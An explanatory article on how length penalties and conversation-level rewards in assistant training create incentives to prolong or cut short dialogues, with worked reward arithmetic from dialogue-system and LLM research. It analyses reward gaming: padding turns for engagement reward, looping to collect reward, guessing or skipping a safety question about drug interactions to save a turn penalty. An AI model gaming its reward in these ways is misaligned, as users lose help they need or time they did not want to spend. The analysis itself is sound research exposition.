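# Length and efficiency penalties in conversation rewards, and the incentive to prolong or cut short a dialogue

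## Background: how a whole conversation is scored in training

A length penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI assistant's training reward based on the length of a conversation. Length can mean the amount of text the user and assistant write and read, the number of exchanges, or the work the conversation requires of the user. Rewarding whole conversations can give the assistant an incentive to prolong them. Designers use the penalty to counter this, but it can also lead the assistant to stop before the user has what they came for.

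Both effects come from the way these systems learn. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token from a huge amount of human writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes something, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward doesn't include the reason for the score, so training reinforces whatever reliably raises it, whether or not the designers intended it.

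### One reply or the whole conversation

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators read a conversation up to some point and rank several candidates for the assistant's next reply. Their rankings supply the reward. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants rarely ask what the user means. In one of their examples, a query contains the word "football", and GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. An annotator who sees only that next reply compares a complete answer with a clarifying question, and can easily prefer the answer even when it rests on a guess.

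The remedy was to judge the model's first response after one more exchange. Simulated users answered the clarifying question, the model replied again, and the preference went to the first response that led to the right answer for more users. Across three small base models, this raised the match between given and wanted answers (the F1 score) by 4 to 5%. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the model would not learn to ask needless questions. This tie-break is about the smallest length penalty one could design, since even a slight improvement in the result justifies an extra exchange.

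Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, make the more general point that replies can each score well without producing a conversation that scores well. In their example, a user wants an engaging article. The assistant drafts an introduction and then lists some conclusions. Each piece is fine alone, but the article is not coherent. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone would have scored poorly as a reply but helped the article. So they scored each candidate reply by sampling several ways the conversation might continue, scoring each resulting conversation as a whole, and averaging the scores. On a document-editing task, models trained this way produced documents closer to the target than models trained on immediate rewards, and users had less text to read. Questions therefore need not make a conversation longer if they save a round of corrections.

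A conversation-level reward is one score for a complete conversation, used in training instead of, or alongside, scores for single replies. Its drawback is that one number at the end does not show which turn was responsible for it. Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, compared the two kinds of score on enquiries that could span several subjects, such as a hotel search combined with other bookings. Their system succeeded in 58.0% of simulated dialogues before reinforcement learning, 71.6% after training with a score for the whole dialogue, and 73.0% after training with a hand-designed score for each turn. The difference between the two methods is small compared with the gain from either. The per-turn score also required someone to specify what a good turn looks like, which is feasible for hotel searches but much harder for help with an essay.

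### Simulated users and group-relative training

Scoring whole conversations requires thousands of them, including several different continuations from the same point, which no real person can supply. Designers usually use a user simulator instead, nowadays a language model that plays the user. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, for example, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) gave the simulator, Qwen3-32B, task details that the assistant could not see. The assistant could learn them by asking questions or showing drafts.

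A simulated user loses no time in a long conversation, so the reward accounts for the burden such a conversation puts on a real person only if it includes an explicit term for it. An assistant may also do well with the simulator and badly with people. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users their most important next step.

Many current projects then apply group-relative training, usually under the abbreviation GRPO. The algorithm samples several conversations for the same task and compares each with the rest of its group:

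advantage = (reward of this conversation − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes the assistant's choices more likely if they come from a conversation with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. If two of four conversations succeed with a reward of 1 and two fail with a reward of 0, the successes get an advantage of about +0.87 and the failures about −0.87. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses the same method, sampling complete conversations with a simulator that stays fixed while the assistant learns.

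If all four conversations succeed, even a small length penalty means that length alone determines which of them the training encourages. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a difference of a few thousandths of a point can affect training as strongly as the difference between success and failure did.

### From train timetables to a charge per turn

The practice of weighing a dialogue's success against its length is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers building spoken systems that gave train times had no agreed way to compare them. One Italian system, Agent A, checked each item separately ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). Another, Agent B, included its checks in the next question. In sample dialogues about the same evening train from Turin to Milan, A took 23 utterances and B took 10. But A also completed more of its transactions, and nobody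 could say whether that mattered more than the length of its dialogues.

In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula for this:

performance = α · N(κ) − (w₁ · N(c₁) + w₂ · N(c₂) + …)

Here κ measures how often the right information passed between user and system, corrected for chance. Each c measures something the system should minimize, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs after a misunderstanding. N converts κ and each c to a common scale, the number of standard deviations from the average. The evaluator asks users how satisfied they were and fits the weights α and w that best predict their answers.

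The paper applies this method to invented data for sixteen users. Success got a weight of 0.40 and repairs got 0.78. The final formula left out the number of utterances, which added nothing significant once repairs were included (the two were correlated at 0.91). Agent B scored higher overall despite its lower success, but the difference was only a trend. In this founding example, then, users disliked having to correct the machine, and length was mostly a symptom of that. Walker and colleagues also conceded that their measure of success could not distinguish a better solution from a worse one, such as an express train from a local one, and that the better solutions might come from dialogues that took more utterances or repairs.

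PARADISE was soon used to train systems as well as judge them. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011; first published in 2000) used a fitted PARADISE formula as the reward for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. ELVIS learned from 219 dialogues with 73 users, and in a small test with six new users, the learned strategy beat the random mixture of strategies it had started from. Walker had considered simpler rewards but thought none was enough alone. For example, effort depends too much on the task, and a measure of satisfaction leaves out the need to complete it.

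Later work kept the division into success and cost, and according to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), most evaluation studies still followed PARADISE. Fitting the weights to users was less common in training, where designers mostly set them by hand. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) defined the final reward as 20 for success minus the number of turns. In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) used 20 for success and −1 per turn as their baseline, for consistency with earlier work, and remarked that researchers rarely considered the balance between the two.

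Other papers rescaled the numbers but kept the per-turn penalty at a twentieth of the maximum reward for success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave 1 for success and subtracted 0.05 per turn. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) gave up to 2 for success and subtracted 0.1 per turn "to encourage short sessions".

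*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) includes a dialogue that illustrates this scheme. A simulated user asks for a bus from a place the service does not cover. The system asks what time they want to travel (−1), and the user answers. The system asks for the time again (−1), and the user objects that the system already knew it. The system then asks where they want to go (−1), looks up the trip and reports that nothing matches, which counts as a success (+20). The total is 20 − 3 = 17.

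The repeated question reduced the total by as much as each of the two useful ones, because the penalty is the same for every turn. Without the repetition, the total would have been 18, only one point higher. The difference was larger in training because Shi and Yu also applied a discount factor of 0.9, so each turn of delay shrinks a later reward by a tenth. Counted from the first question, the dialogue is then worth about 11.9, compared with about 14.3 without the repetition. Most of that gap comes from the late arrival of the 20 points. The discount is therefore a second length penalty, and the −1 per turn alone understates how much a longer dialogue loses.

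### The assumption behind the charge

Chen and colleagues state the assumption behind the turn penalty, that "shorter dialogue is better." This is nearly true for a bus enquiry. The user arrives with a fixed goal made up of a departure point, a destination and a time, and the system needs only those three items. The shortest successful dialogue is therefore also the most competent one, and every extra turn is a repetition or a repair. Success is easy to check, and users don't call for the sake of conversation.

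The assumption weakens as the system has more search constraints to collect. According to Ultes and colleagues, too large a reward for success gives a system little reason to avoid irritating repetitions, provided the dialogue eventually succeeds, while too small a reward leads it to offer solutions before it has found out what the user needs. They adjusted the standard success reward of 20 points for six kinds of search, keeping the penalty at 1 point per turn. For Cambridge restaurants, with three constraints, they lowered the reward to 14, and the success rate fell from 88.8% to 86.2%. For laptops, with eleven constraints, the standard reward had made the system stop asking questions too soon. When they raised it to 47, the success rate rose from 44.6% to 54.6% and the average dialogue grew from 7.5 turns to 8.7.

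The average reward can rise even as the success rate falls. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, on an enquiry task with many constraints and noisy speech recognition, a new component raised the average reward from 0.415 to 0.507 but lowered the success rate from 74.4% to 71.3%. Dialogues shortened from 6.6 turns to 4.1, and the smaller turn penalty outweighed the extra failures. The users were simulated, and further training later raised the success rate above its starting point.

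Today's assistants mostly have no fixed list of slots to determine how many questions are worth asking. Someone who wants help with an article may not know what they want until they have seen a draft. Zeng and colleagues let the assistant learn through training which action to take, and by the end questions made up 0.0% of its actions in mathematics, where the problem states everything, 2.9% in coding and 32.7% in document writing. A flat penalty on each exchange lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the exchange was useful in that conversation.

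The reward has also changed. A bus system earned nothing for being pleasant to talk to. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty for tokens, but their reward also includes a judge's score for how engaging and interactive the conversation was, and a commercial assistant may earn reward when users stay longer or come back. How does the old length penalty affect such an assistant when another part of the same reward may encourage it to keep the user involved?

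## When a reward makes it pay to continue, and when to stop

Whether a reward favors continuing or stopping depends on the point the conversation has reached. At almost any point, an assistant can finish with its best answer or keep the exchange going with something such as a question, a draft or an offer of more help. Each choice has an expected reward, which is the average reward over the ways the conversation might then go. Each choice also leaves the user better or worse off.

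A reward creates an incentive to prolong a conversation when continuing has the higher expected reward but doesn't help the user, or harms them. It creates an incentive to cut the conversation short when ending has the higher expected reward but continuing would serve the user better. These incentives can change from turn to turn, so a single dialogue can contain an incentive to cut short at the second turn and an incentive to prolong at the ninth. Neither exists when the reward and the user's interest favor the same choice, however long the conversation is.

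The comparison must include only alternatives that the assistant can bring about. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), which defines incentives using causal diagrams, criticizes an earlier definition for including events that an agent cannot feasibly achieve. For example, a large reward for a fiftieth turn creates no incentive if users always leave by the tenth.

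An incentive in this sense depends on the reward and the situation, not on what a trained model tends to do. A model may never have discovered a way to prolong a conversation that raises its reward, and it may also have habits that its reward doesn't favour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive exists when the best possible policies (rules for choosing what to do) would gain from controlling some outcome, while an intention concerns why the agent chose the policy it has.

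Such habits can come from the training algorithm itself. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests, includes one for the common programming mistake of treating every ending as worth exactly zero. An agent can move back and forth between two positions until time runs out, or step to a third position, which ends the episode. Every step earns a point in one version, so the agent should stay, and loses a point in the other, so it should leave. An algorithm biased towards leaving does well when steps lose points and badly when they earn them. Anyone who ran only the version that suits the bias would mistake it for skill. The same could happen with an assistant tested only on tasks where it is best to finish quickly.

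Designers have to define what is good for the user separately, because neither the reward nor the model's habits determine it. They usually do this with some measure of task success, which can be wrong.

### The break-even rule

One more turn raises the expected reward when

Δp · V + ΔE > c

Here Δp is how much the turn raises the chance of success, V is the reward for success, ΔE is any gain in engagement reward (the part of the reward that rises when users seem involved, talk longer or come back), and c is the penalty for the turn.

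Ignoring engagement for now, the old scheme gives 20 points for success and −1 per turn. To increase the expected reward, a question must therefore raise the chance of success by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. A question that raises it from 60% to 64% gains 0.8 points but loses 1 for the extra turn, so the reward favours guessing. Many users would answer one more question per conversation to avoid one failure in 25, and for them the reward creates an incentive to cut the dialogue too short.

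Some tasks earn no reward until several turns later. Suppose success is worth 20 points, each turn carries a 1-point penalty, and an assistant needs six more turns to finish and will certainly fail if it stops now. With a 40% chance of success, continuing is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points on average. With a 25% chance, it is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so stopping is better. The break-even chance is 30%. The assistant has to compare stopping with the best plan available from that point on. If it judged each turn separately, it would stop even when continuing is better, because the first five turns add nothing by themselves.

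An engagement reward means that a smaller gain in the chance of success can justify another turn. Suppose each extra turn carries a penalty of 1 point and success earns 20. If each extra turn also earns 0.6 points for engagement, the net penalty falls to 0.4, and a question needs to raise the chance of success by only 2 percentage points to make up for it. If each extra turn earns 1.2 points for engagement, even a useless turn increases the total reward.

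Penalties for turns already taken should not affect the decision to continue, because they apply either way. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* combined the 20-point reward with a limit of 25 turns. Before discounting, a dialogue that succeeds on turn 23 scores −3, which is worse than failing on turn 1 (−1). An assistant that could foresee this at the start would score higher by ending the dialogue immediately. But after 22 turns, it has lost 22 points whether or not it continues, so it is worth losing one more point for a good chance at 20.

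Ending a call immediately can be a dialogue system's best strategy. Barzilay's lecture slides *Dialogue Systems* (2004) compare three ways for a speech system to get a day and a month from a caller. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each turn, 10 for each recognition error and 5 for each missing value. Saying goodbye at once has a total penalty of 1 + 2 × 5 = 11. Asking for the whole date and then closing has an expected penalty of 2 plus 20 times the error rate. Asking for the day and month separately has an expected penalty of 3 plus 20 times the error rate for these simpler answers. Separate questions are better than a single question if they cut the error rate by more than 5 percentage points. If the error rate is above 45% for both approaches, saying goodbye at once has the lowest expected penalty.

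*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a trained model as it runs, with no further training. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is. For each question it could ask, it then estimates how much the possible answers would improve its final decision on average. It subtracts a fixed penalty from each estimate and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

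The method has two weaknesses. It relies on the model's own probability estimates, and it considers only the next question, so it could stop too early in a case like the six-turn one above. Its treatment of stakes is more useful to reward designers. Dong and colleagues gave 1 point for guessing the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis. If the penalty per question is the same, a question about a diagnosis is worth asking even if it raises the probability of a correct answer by only a tenth as much. A training reward that gives 20 points for every success doesn't reflect this difference in stakes.

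Δp can also be negative. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged their assistant to ask more clarifying questions, its task score fell in mathematics, coding and writing, even before any deduction for the user's effort.

### Length has a price even without a penalty

Suppose there is no length penalty and a judge scores each reply between 0 and 1. The first two replies score 0.9 each, and a third would score 0.5. The third reply would raise the conversation's reward from 1.8 to 2.3 if the reward is the sum of the scores, but lower it from 0.9 to about 0.77 if the reward is their mean.

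When the reward is the sum of the reply scores, any reply that scores above zero raises it, even a poor one, whereas a mean rises only if the reply scores above the average so far. Under a mean, the assistant therefore does best to stop after a strong start, even if a weaker next reply would have contained the one thing the user still needed. After a bad start, the mean encourages the assistant to continue. A reply worth 0.5 after one worth 0.3 lifts the average to 0.4, so the assistant can raise its reward after a failure by adding a few harmless pleasantries.

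*MUSE* (2026) averages the scores of all the user's utterances when it trains a simulated user, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, average the scores of up to four replies by a counselling model. The incentive to stop early matters less in such set-ups because a preset limit largely determines when the conversation ends. It would matter more for an assistant that decides when to end the conversation.

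The effect of summing rewards is well known in imitation learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a demonstrator moves from the first of three positions to the second and then to the goal. The learned reward is about 0.3 for the first move, 0.48 for the last, and close to zero for stepping back. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the direct route is worth about 0.77. An agent that steps back from the second position and repeats the first move before going to the goal collects about 1.06, because it earns the first reward twice and loses almost nothing by stepping back. If rewards are always negative, the agent instead learns to finish quickly, whether or not it has done what the demonstrator did.

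*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that in every environment, agents trained on positive rewards failed to learn the task and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where an episode could end early only if the agent completed the task. In an environment with several possible endings, they shortened the episodes but also lowered the success rate. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task because an ending there generally means success. Conversations are more like the environment with several endings, since they can end when users have what they want, when users give up, or when the assistant settles for a guess.

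Summing the scores does less harm if they measure progress. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight practice environments in which a model interacts with a simulated user. In one, a puzzle game, the model earns reward for an answer only by the amount it improves on the best answer so far, so padding adds no reward.

Even a small rule can make a longer dialogue score higher. In another of these environments, the model must find the missing details of a vague request. Each important detail it finds earns 1.0, a question that covers two details at once loses 0.2, and turns carry no penalty by default. Two important details therefore earn 2.0 if the model asks about them separately and at most 1.8 if it asks about both together. The deduction is meant to encourage focused questions, but it also rewards taking an extra turn. Any per-turn penalty above 0.2 would reverse that.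 Qian and colleagues used this environment only for testing, so none of their models trained on the rule.

Discounting is another hidden penalty, and it acted as a second length penalty in the bus dialogue. At 0.95 per turn, a success worth 1 now is worth 0.86 after three turns and 0.74 after six. If only success is rewarded, discounting never makes quitting the better choice, because even a heavily discounted success is worth more than zero. But it can favor an early guess, because a question that delays the answer by one turn has to raise the chance of success by a factor of more than 1/0.95. An assistant that is 90% sure needs to reach about 94.7%, while one that is 20% sure needs only 21.1%. A flat penalty of 1 per turn against a success reward of 20 requires a gain of 5 percentage points in both cases, so discounting discourages questions less when the assistant knows little.

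Qian and colleagues compared summed with discounted rewards, using no turn penalty and a limit of 16 turns. Discounting raised the average score across the eight environments from 0.508 to 0.565 for their larger model and from 0.466 to 0.527 for the smaller one. The models also earned their rewards earlier, on a measure that gives early gains more weight. But the useful part of the conversation did not get shorter. The larger model earned its last reward after 6.6 turns on average, compared with 6.2 under summing. Discounting seems to have taught the models to use their turns better, an improvement that conversation length alone would not show.

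A cap on turns leaves the reward unchanged until the dialogue exceeds the limit, when the assistant loses all of it. If 16 turns are allowed and the task needs 4, the assistant can waste 12 without lowering its reward. If the task needs all 16, one wasted question loses the assistant the whole reward. The assistant therefore has no reason to hurry early on and a strong reason to guess near the end, when the user may have put in the most effort.

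### Cases that length cannot settle

Two people each spend six turns planning a trip with an assistant. In the first conversation, every question changes the itinerary. In the second, the plan is finished after three turns, and the assistant spends the other three restating it and asking whether it sounds good. The old scheme subtracts one point per turn, so both conversations score 20 − 6 = 14. The penalty discourages the padding only if training also samples a three-turn version of the second conversation, which would score 17. Since this reward never favors prolonging the conversation, a model that pads anyway is repeating behavior it already had. If the reward were instead the sum of the scores for each reply, the three extra turns would have raised the total.

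*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which models how people use online platforms, explains why session length is a poor measure of how much users benefit. People may stay because each item is still worth their time, or because the next one is hard to resist even after the visit has stopped being worthwhile, a quality the paper calls moreishness. If each worthwhile item leaves a user 1 point better off than whatever else they could be doing, and each item after that leaves them 1 point worse off, a session of ten worthwhile items adds up to 10 points. A session of five worthwhile items followed by five irresistible ones is just as long but adds up to 0. Session length rises reliably with the user's benefit only if nothing is moreish.

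Keeping conversations short doesn't guarantee quality either. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the counselling model wrote at most four new replies in each training conversation. Its reward kept rising during training, but its results on a separate counselling benchmark improved at first and then declined.

A tutor who withholds an answer is a harder case. Suppose a student asks for the solution to an equation and gets a hint. If success means having the right answer, three rounds of hints lose 3 points and gain nothing, so the reward favours a shorter lesson. But if success means solving the next equation alone, and the hints raise the chance of that from 30% to 70%, they add 8 points for the same 3-point penalty. An engineer who needs the solution in the middle of a job gets nothing she wanted from the hints, so for her the same conversation is needlessly long.

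A lonely user who wants to keep talking has no task to complete, so Δp is zero. A turn penalty alone then favours ending the conversation quickly, while adding an engagement reward of more than a point per turn favours continuing it indefinitely. Neither reward depends on whether the conversation benefits the user. It might be the best hour of their day, or it might replace a call to a sister who would have answered. The user's wish to continue is some evidence of benefit, but a conversation that was compelling without being beneficial would produce the same wish, and the transcript may not show the difference.

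Someone asks how many tablets of a painkiller they can take and wants a short answer. Suppose one in fifty people who ask this also takes a medicine that makes the usual dose dangerous. Asking about other medicines would raise the chance of a safe answer from 98% to 100%. If success earns 20 points, that increase is worth 0.4 points, less than the 1 point deducted for the extra turn, so the assistant scores higher by not asking. If the designer valued a safe answer at 200 points, the question would be worth 4 points. The standard reward therefore creates an incentive to cut the dialogue short, even though one more exchange would serve the user better than the short answer they asked for. The assistant could instead add a one-sentence warning to its answer, which would lower its score under a penalty on text but not under a penalty on turns.

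## What a penalty can count: tokens, turns or the user's effort

A length penalty limits only what it counts, so an assistant under a turn penalty, for example, can write longer turns without being penalized. Recent rewards differ considerably in what they count, and most also stop counting at some point.

### Tokens, up to a ceiling

Wu and colleagues penalize text. Their reward for a whole conversation is

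reward = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity score

The task score measures how similar the finished document is to a target, the share of tests that a program passes, or whether a mathematical answer is correct. The token count covers everything the user reads and writes. A language model judges the conversation and gives it an interactivity score between 0 and 1. The penalty weight λ is 0.0005 per token in coding and mathematics and 0.0001 per token in document writing.

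At a penalty of 0.0005 per token, an exchange of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.05, so it must raise the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points to break even, the same as a turn in the old dialogue systems. An exchange of 20 tokens needs to raise that chance by only 1 point, so the penalty is much lower for brief questions.

The "min" in the formula caps the penalty at 1. The penalty reaches that cap at 1/λ tokens, which is 2,000 in coding and mathematics and 10,000 in document writing, and further text does not increase it. If a maths conversation is at 1,900 tokens and the assistant adds a 400-token explanation, the first 100 tokens add 0.05 to the penalty and the other 300 add nothing.

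Ordinary maths conversations were long enough for this to matter. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the assistant alone averaged 3,400 tokens per maths conversation before training, and 2,370 in the version that solved the most problems. Coding conversations averaged 1,590 tokens before training. Document conversations averaged about 2,500, well below their ceiling of 10,000. Wu and colleagues chose the lower weight for documents because document lengths vary so much that a higher one could easily have pushed the penalty to its maximum.

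The ceiling probably mattered less in training than these averages suggest. Wu and colleagues scored each reply by simulating at most the next two turns, so the count for an early reply could be below 2,000 even if the full conversation would have exceeded it. The penalty could therefore discourage long replies early in a conversation.

Below the ceiling, a 200-token exchange in mathematics has to raise the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points to break even. The penalty in the break-even rule is zero beyond the ceiling, so any improvement is enough, including a slightly higher interactivity score that doesn't benefit the user. The incentive to prolong the dialogue can therefore return in the longest conversations, where the user has already read the most.

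Wu and colleagues introduced the ceiling to keep the penalty in balance with the rest of the reward. Without it, a maths conversation of 6,000 tokens would lose 3 points, three times what a correct answer earns, so the assistant would score higher by giving a wrong answer at once. With the ceiling, a correct answer never scores below a wrong one if their interactivity scores are equal. Lowering λ would let the penalty keep growing over longer conversations, but it would also reduce the penalty for padding. At 0.0001, the penalty in mathematics would grow up to 10,000 tokens, but 100 tokens of padding would lose only 0.01.

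A token count also treats argument and filler alike. Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026), in *CollabSciReM*, adapted Wu and colleagues' general reward to conversations about research. Their formula has an uncapped token term and adds scores for justification, logical flow and novelty. For comparison, they also trained models on the same data with the general reward. On a set of difficult science questions, the general reward cut one model's average response from 1,644 tokens to 479, while the adapted reward cut it to 611.

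Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that the general reward makes answers shorter but less scientifically rigorous. A judge model compared conversations about 300 papers and chose the adapted reward's version 65.3% of the time even when the responses were equally long, so the difference was not only in length. Since both rewards include a token term, the experiment can't show how much of the lost rigour came from penalizing text and how much from not rewarding rigour.

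### A mixture of turns and visible text

Zeng and colleagues combine three counts in one effort score:

effort = 0.5 · (user messages ÷ N) + 0.1 · min(1, user tokens ÷ Bᵤ) + 0.4 · min(1, assistant tokens ÷ Bₐ)

reward = task score − 0.01 · effort

N is the maximum number of turns, which is 4 in mathematics and 6 in coding and writing. Bᵤ and Bₐ are limits on how much of the user's and the assistant's text counts. In the writing task, they are 2,000 tokens for the user and 900 for the assistant.

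The effort score lies between 0 and 1, so the whole penalty can't exceed 0.01. An extra turn in mathematics lowers the reward by 0.00125 points, not counting the penalty for its text. To offset that, a question needs to raise the chance of success by only about an eighth of a percentage point, compared with 5 percentage points in the old scheme. Because the weight is so small, effort matters mostly when all the conversations in a training group have equal task scores.

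The text limits are also ceilings, so once a conversation reaches them, longer messages add no further penalty. Zeng and colleagues describe the limits as budgets per turn but compare them with totals for the whole conversation, so a conversation can reach them quickly. In the writing task, only 900 tokens count, and a single draft can run to 1,536. After training, the assistant showed users an average of 960 tokens per writing conversation, slightly over the limit. The turn term, however, keeps growing until the conversation reaches its maximum number of turns. Another exchange therefore always lowers the reward, whereas in Wu and colleagues' scheme it may add no penalty once the conversation is long enough.

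Zeng and colleagues also don't count text that the user never reads. Before the assistant shows a draft, it predicts how the user would reply, and if it expects an objection, it revises the draft, up to three times. In the writing task, one such round can produce 7,168 tokens of drafts and predictions, of which the user sees only one draft.

This exclusion seems sensible if the aim is to protect the user's attention. It lets the assistant fix a mistake privately instead of showing a draft, getting a complaint and writing a second draft. But the user still has to wait while the assistant writes four versions, and none of the three terms measures time. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate the hidden text, which matters to whoever runs the system.

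### How hard the questions are to answer

A short question can take a lot of work to answer. "Which version of the library are you using?" is eight words long, but the user may have to search through several files to find out. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, therefore penalize questions by how much effort they take to answer. Their method, PPP, combines a task score with one reward for the quality of the questions and another for following the user's preferences.

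Sun and colleagues trained an agent, a model that works on a task with software tools, to find the functions that needed changing to fix a reported bug in a program and to answer difficult research questions by searching documents. To give the agent something to ask about, they used a language model to make the requests vague, which shortened the bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11. Only the simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano in training, had the full requests.

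The simulated user answers the agent's questions and also judges how much effort each one takes. Effort is low if the answer is in the full request. It is medium if the answer isn't there and the user has to think before replying that they don't know. It is high if the user would have to do extra work, such as looking through the code. The reward for the agent's questions is then

question reward = 0.05 if every question is of low effort − 0.1 for each medium question − 0.5 for each high one

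A perfect task score is 1, and a high-effort question has to raise the expected task score by 0.5 to be worth asking. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, and ten of them earn the same 0.05 as one. An assistant can therefore ask any number of low-effort questions, in messages of any length, without lowering this part of the reward.

The reward for following preferences counts some of what the other part of the reward omits, depending on the user. One simulated user dislikes questions, so the agent loses 1 point if it asks any. Another wants at least three, so the agent loses 1 point for each one missing, or 3 points if it asks none. The same number of questions can therefore be penalized differently for different users, which reflects how people differ better than a flat turn penalty does.

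Sun and colleagues limit the total reward to between 0 and 1 when they compare conversations, which weakens the penalties at the extremes. An agent that fails the task completely has a task score of 0, and penalties can't push its reward any lower, so failing after five high-effort questions scores the same as failing after none. Likewise, an agent with a perfect task score gains nothing from the bonus.

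It isn't clear from their description whether a conversation without questions earns the bonus. Read literally, "every question is of low effort" is true if there are no questions. But Sun and colleagues say that the bonus should encourage necessary questions, and it could hardly do that if silence earned it too. Their preliminary experiments point the same way:

| Reward for questions | Questions asked | Good questions | Share that were good |
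|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 89.6% |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.7% |

Adding the bonus made the agent ask about a third more questions. If silence had earned the same bonus, the agent would have had more reason to stay quiet, since any question risked losing it. The table also shows that the penalty removed 70% of the good questions along with nearly all the bad ones, and that the bonus brought back only some of the good ones. A question counts as good here if the user can answer it easily, so the answers to the lost questions may not have been useful.

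Sun and colleagues also recognize that an agent can create work for the user by not asking questions. In their evaluation, they class a whole session as high effort if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without ever asking a question, because the user then has to find and correct the error.

In the main experiments, the penalty on difficult questions didn't noticeably harm the agent's work. The score for finding the right functions was 38.6 before training and 56.3 after it with all three parts of the reward. Training on the task score alone gave almost the same result, 56.8, but only 42% of sessions stayed at low effort, compared with 76% under the full reward. When Sun and colleagues kept the preference reward and removed only the question reward, the task score was 53.4 and the share of low-effort sessions fell to 38%. They attribute the lower task score to the agent sending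 many poor questions instead of asking about what was blocking its progress.

The agent also learned when to ask questions. The share of sessions in which it asked at least one rose from 50% to 100% when the bug report was vague, but stayed low when the report was precise. During training, the average number of questions per session grew from 0.5 to 1.2, almost entirely because the agent asked more easy questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined.

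Real users found the trained agent more demanding than simulated users had. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience for 300 sessions, in each of which a participant worked on bug reports with one of three agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They rated it 3.75 overall, above its untrained version (3.45) and close to GPT-5 (3.79). But it asked more high-effort questions than either of the other agents, although it had asked almost none in simulation. Some participants complained that it asked too much or kept returning to details they couldn't provide. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how simulated and real users judge effort.

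The main weakness of user effort as a unit is that it depends on a model's estimate of what a person would find difficult, whereas anyone can check a count of tokens or turns. In this case, the model also had the full request when it made the estimate.

### The same letter at five prices

Suppose a user wants a letter to their insurer about a burst pipe. In one version, the user sends a 400-token account of what happened, and the assistant replies with 1,000 tokens containing the letter and some advice. In another, the user only mentions the pipe, and the assistant asks seven brief questions before writing the letter. This version takes eight exchanges, in which the user writes 200 tokens and the assistant 600. The two letters are equally good.

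The penalties below use the weights from the schemes above, with the old rate of a twentieth of a success per turn. The mixture's limit is eight turns instead of six, to fit the longer dialogue. Rows can be compared by the order of the amounts within them, but not by the amounts themselves.

| Penalty | Two long messages | Eight short exchanges | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 per token | 0.70 | 0.40 | Eight exchanges |
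| 0.05 per turn | 0.05 | 0.40 | Two messages |
| Effort of questions, all seven easy | 0 | −0.05 (a bonus) | Eight exchanges |
| Effort of questions, one of them hard | 0 | 0.50 | Two messages |
| Mixture used by Zeng and colleagues | 0.0048 | 0.0078 | Two messages |

The token penalty favors the eight exchanges because they contain less text, and the turn penalty favors the single long exchange. The ranking by effort depends on the questions. If the user can answer all seven from memory, the eight exchanges earn the bonus. If the user has to go up to the loft to read a serial number off the boiler for one of them, the eight exchanges lose half a point, even with the same number of words and turns.

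None of this shows which dialogue was easier for the user. In the first, they had to type 400 tokens without being asked anything, which a penalty on questions doesn't count. A penalty on the user's typing would be twice as large for the first dialogue as for the second. Someone at a keyboard who already has the facts in order may prefer to write everything at once, while someone on a phone may prefer the questions.

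### Trading turns for tokens

An assistant can often use fewer turns by writing more text, or less text by taking more turns. It can avoid extra turns by putting several questions into one message or by covering every possible case in a long answer. It can write less by using a turn to ask which case applies. A penalty on only turns or only text therefore encourages the assistant to use more of the other.

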